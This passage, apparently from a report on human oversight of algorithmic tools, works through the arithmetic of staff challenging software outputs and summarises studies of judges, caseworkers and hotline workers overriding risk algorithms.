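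The table compares two ways to improve on this. The first encourages staff to speak up, so that they voice 90 percent of their doubts. The second helps them notice 80 percent of the wrong outputs without doubting more of the right ones. All figures are averages.

| | Challenges | Errors fixed | Good outputs spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 57.5 | 8 | 4.75 | 3.25 |
| Staff voice 90% of doubts | 103.5 | 14.4 | 8.55 | 5.85 |
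| Staff notice twice as many errors | 67.5 | 16 | 4.75 | 11.25 |

Both changes help, but noticing more errors helps much more and gives the arbiter fewer extra challenges to consider. Encouragement raises correct and mistaken challenges in the same proportion. If *v* is the share of doubts that staff voice, the net gain is

*v* × (50 × 0.4 × 0.8 − 950 × 0.1 × 0.1) = *v* × (16 − 9.5) = 6.5*v*

Encouragement changes only *v*. If the part in brackets is negative, challenges do more harm than good, and encouraging them makes matters worse. Any of these changes to the starting point would make it negative:

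- The arbiter accepts 20 percent of mistaken challenges instead of 10 (16 − 19 = −3).
- Staff doubt 20 percent of the right outputs instead of 10, but notice no more of the wrong ones (again −3).
- The software improves until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong (3.2 − 9.9 = −6.7).

The second change is a risk for simulation training. If the AI fails in every scenario, clinicians may learn to distrust it in general without getting better at recognising its mistakes. Trainers could reduce this risk by including cases in which the AI is right and the obvious human judgement is wrong. The third change means that a hospital has to keep reviewing its challenge process, because one that worked with poor software may do harm after an upgrade.

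The example gives every fixed error and every spoiled output equal weight, but they are seldom equally important. Treating one missed case of sepsis may justify several unnecessary examinations. Spoiling a good output also does less harm if the arbiter responds to a doubtful challenge by ordering another test instead of reversing the decision.

The arbiter's time is limited too. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a worker who can override only a fixed number of recommendations. With one override left and two cases to come, the worker should use it on the first only if the benefit exceeds the expected benefit of using it on the second. It makes sense to save overrides if a few cases matter far more than the rest, and to use them early if the benefits are all similar.

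Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers could override the usual way of assigning housing. Overrides became more common when places opened up, and they peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. The researchers caution that staffing and intake schedules could also explain the timing. A nurse may face a similar informal limit on how often she can object if colleagues stop listening to someone who objects too often. She would then have a good reason to keep a minor doubt to herself, even in a team that would not punish her for raising it.

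### Judges who overrode an algorithm

The arithmetic shows that overrides can do harm, and a study of bail decisions found that they often did. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges had to release most defendants before trial while limiting the number who missed court or were arrested again. An algorithm recommended detaining the defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode it in 18 percent of all cases and in 54 percent of those where it recommended detention.

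A lenient judge releases more people who go on to miss court or be arrested, but may still be good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had chosen which 80 percent to release. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this by extrapolating from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

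About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent.

These judges acted on their own doubts, without an arbiter. In the worked example, letting every voiced doubt change the decision, with no arbiter, would fix 10 errors but spoil 47.5 good outputs. This is a reason to send challenges to a second person, although that person can add their own bias. In the same court, officers who prepared the risk reports could recommend an override in certain situations with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. Perhaps officials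 expected more blame for releasing a defendant who then committed a crime than for keeping a harmless one in jail.

The more successful and less successful judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more successful judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

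*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the explanation based on extra information as suggestive because ten percent of 62 judges is only about six. The estimates for individual judges were also too imprecise to identify reliably who was in the better group, so the court could not have reserved overrides for its best judges.

The finding may also not apply to people who know more about the case. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A nurse who has just examined a patient knows much more than these judges did, including things the software may not have been given.

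Workers on a child-abuse hotline also had extra information, since they had spoken to the caller. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a period when a fault made the workers' screening tool display some wrong risk scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, though they were not always right to disagree.

People don't automatically know when to give their own information more weight. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people tend to combine their judgement with an algorithm's. They rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is more valuable, and too little when it is less valuable.

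Training may help with this. Almog describes a study by Grimon and Mills in which child-protection workers made better decisions about which reports to investigate when they had an algorithm's help. The workers had been trained, and knew that the algorithm used only the family's background and not what the caller had said. Their managers also encouraged them to consult it in team meetings, so the training may not explain all of the improvement.

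A challenge protocol could build in the same comparison by having staff ask, before they object, what they know that isn't in the data the software used. They can answer only if they can see that data. If the sepsis alert in Nevada had listed the data it was based on, Adam Hart could have checked whether the dialysis catheter was included.
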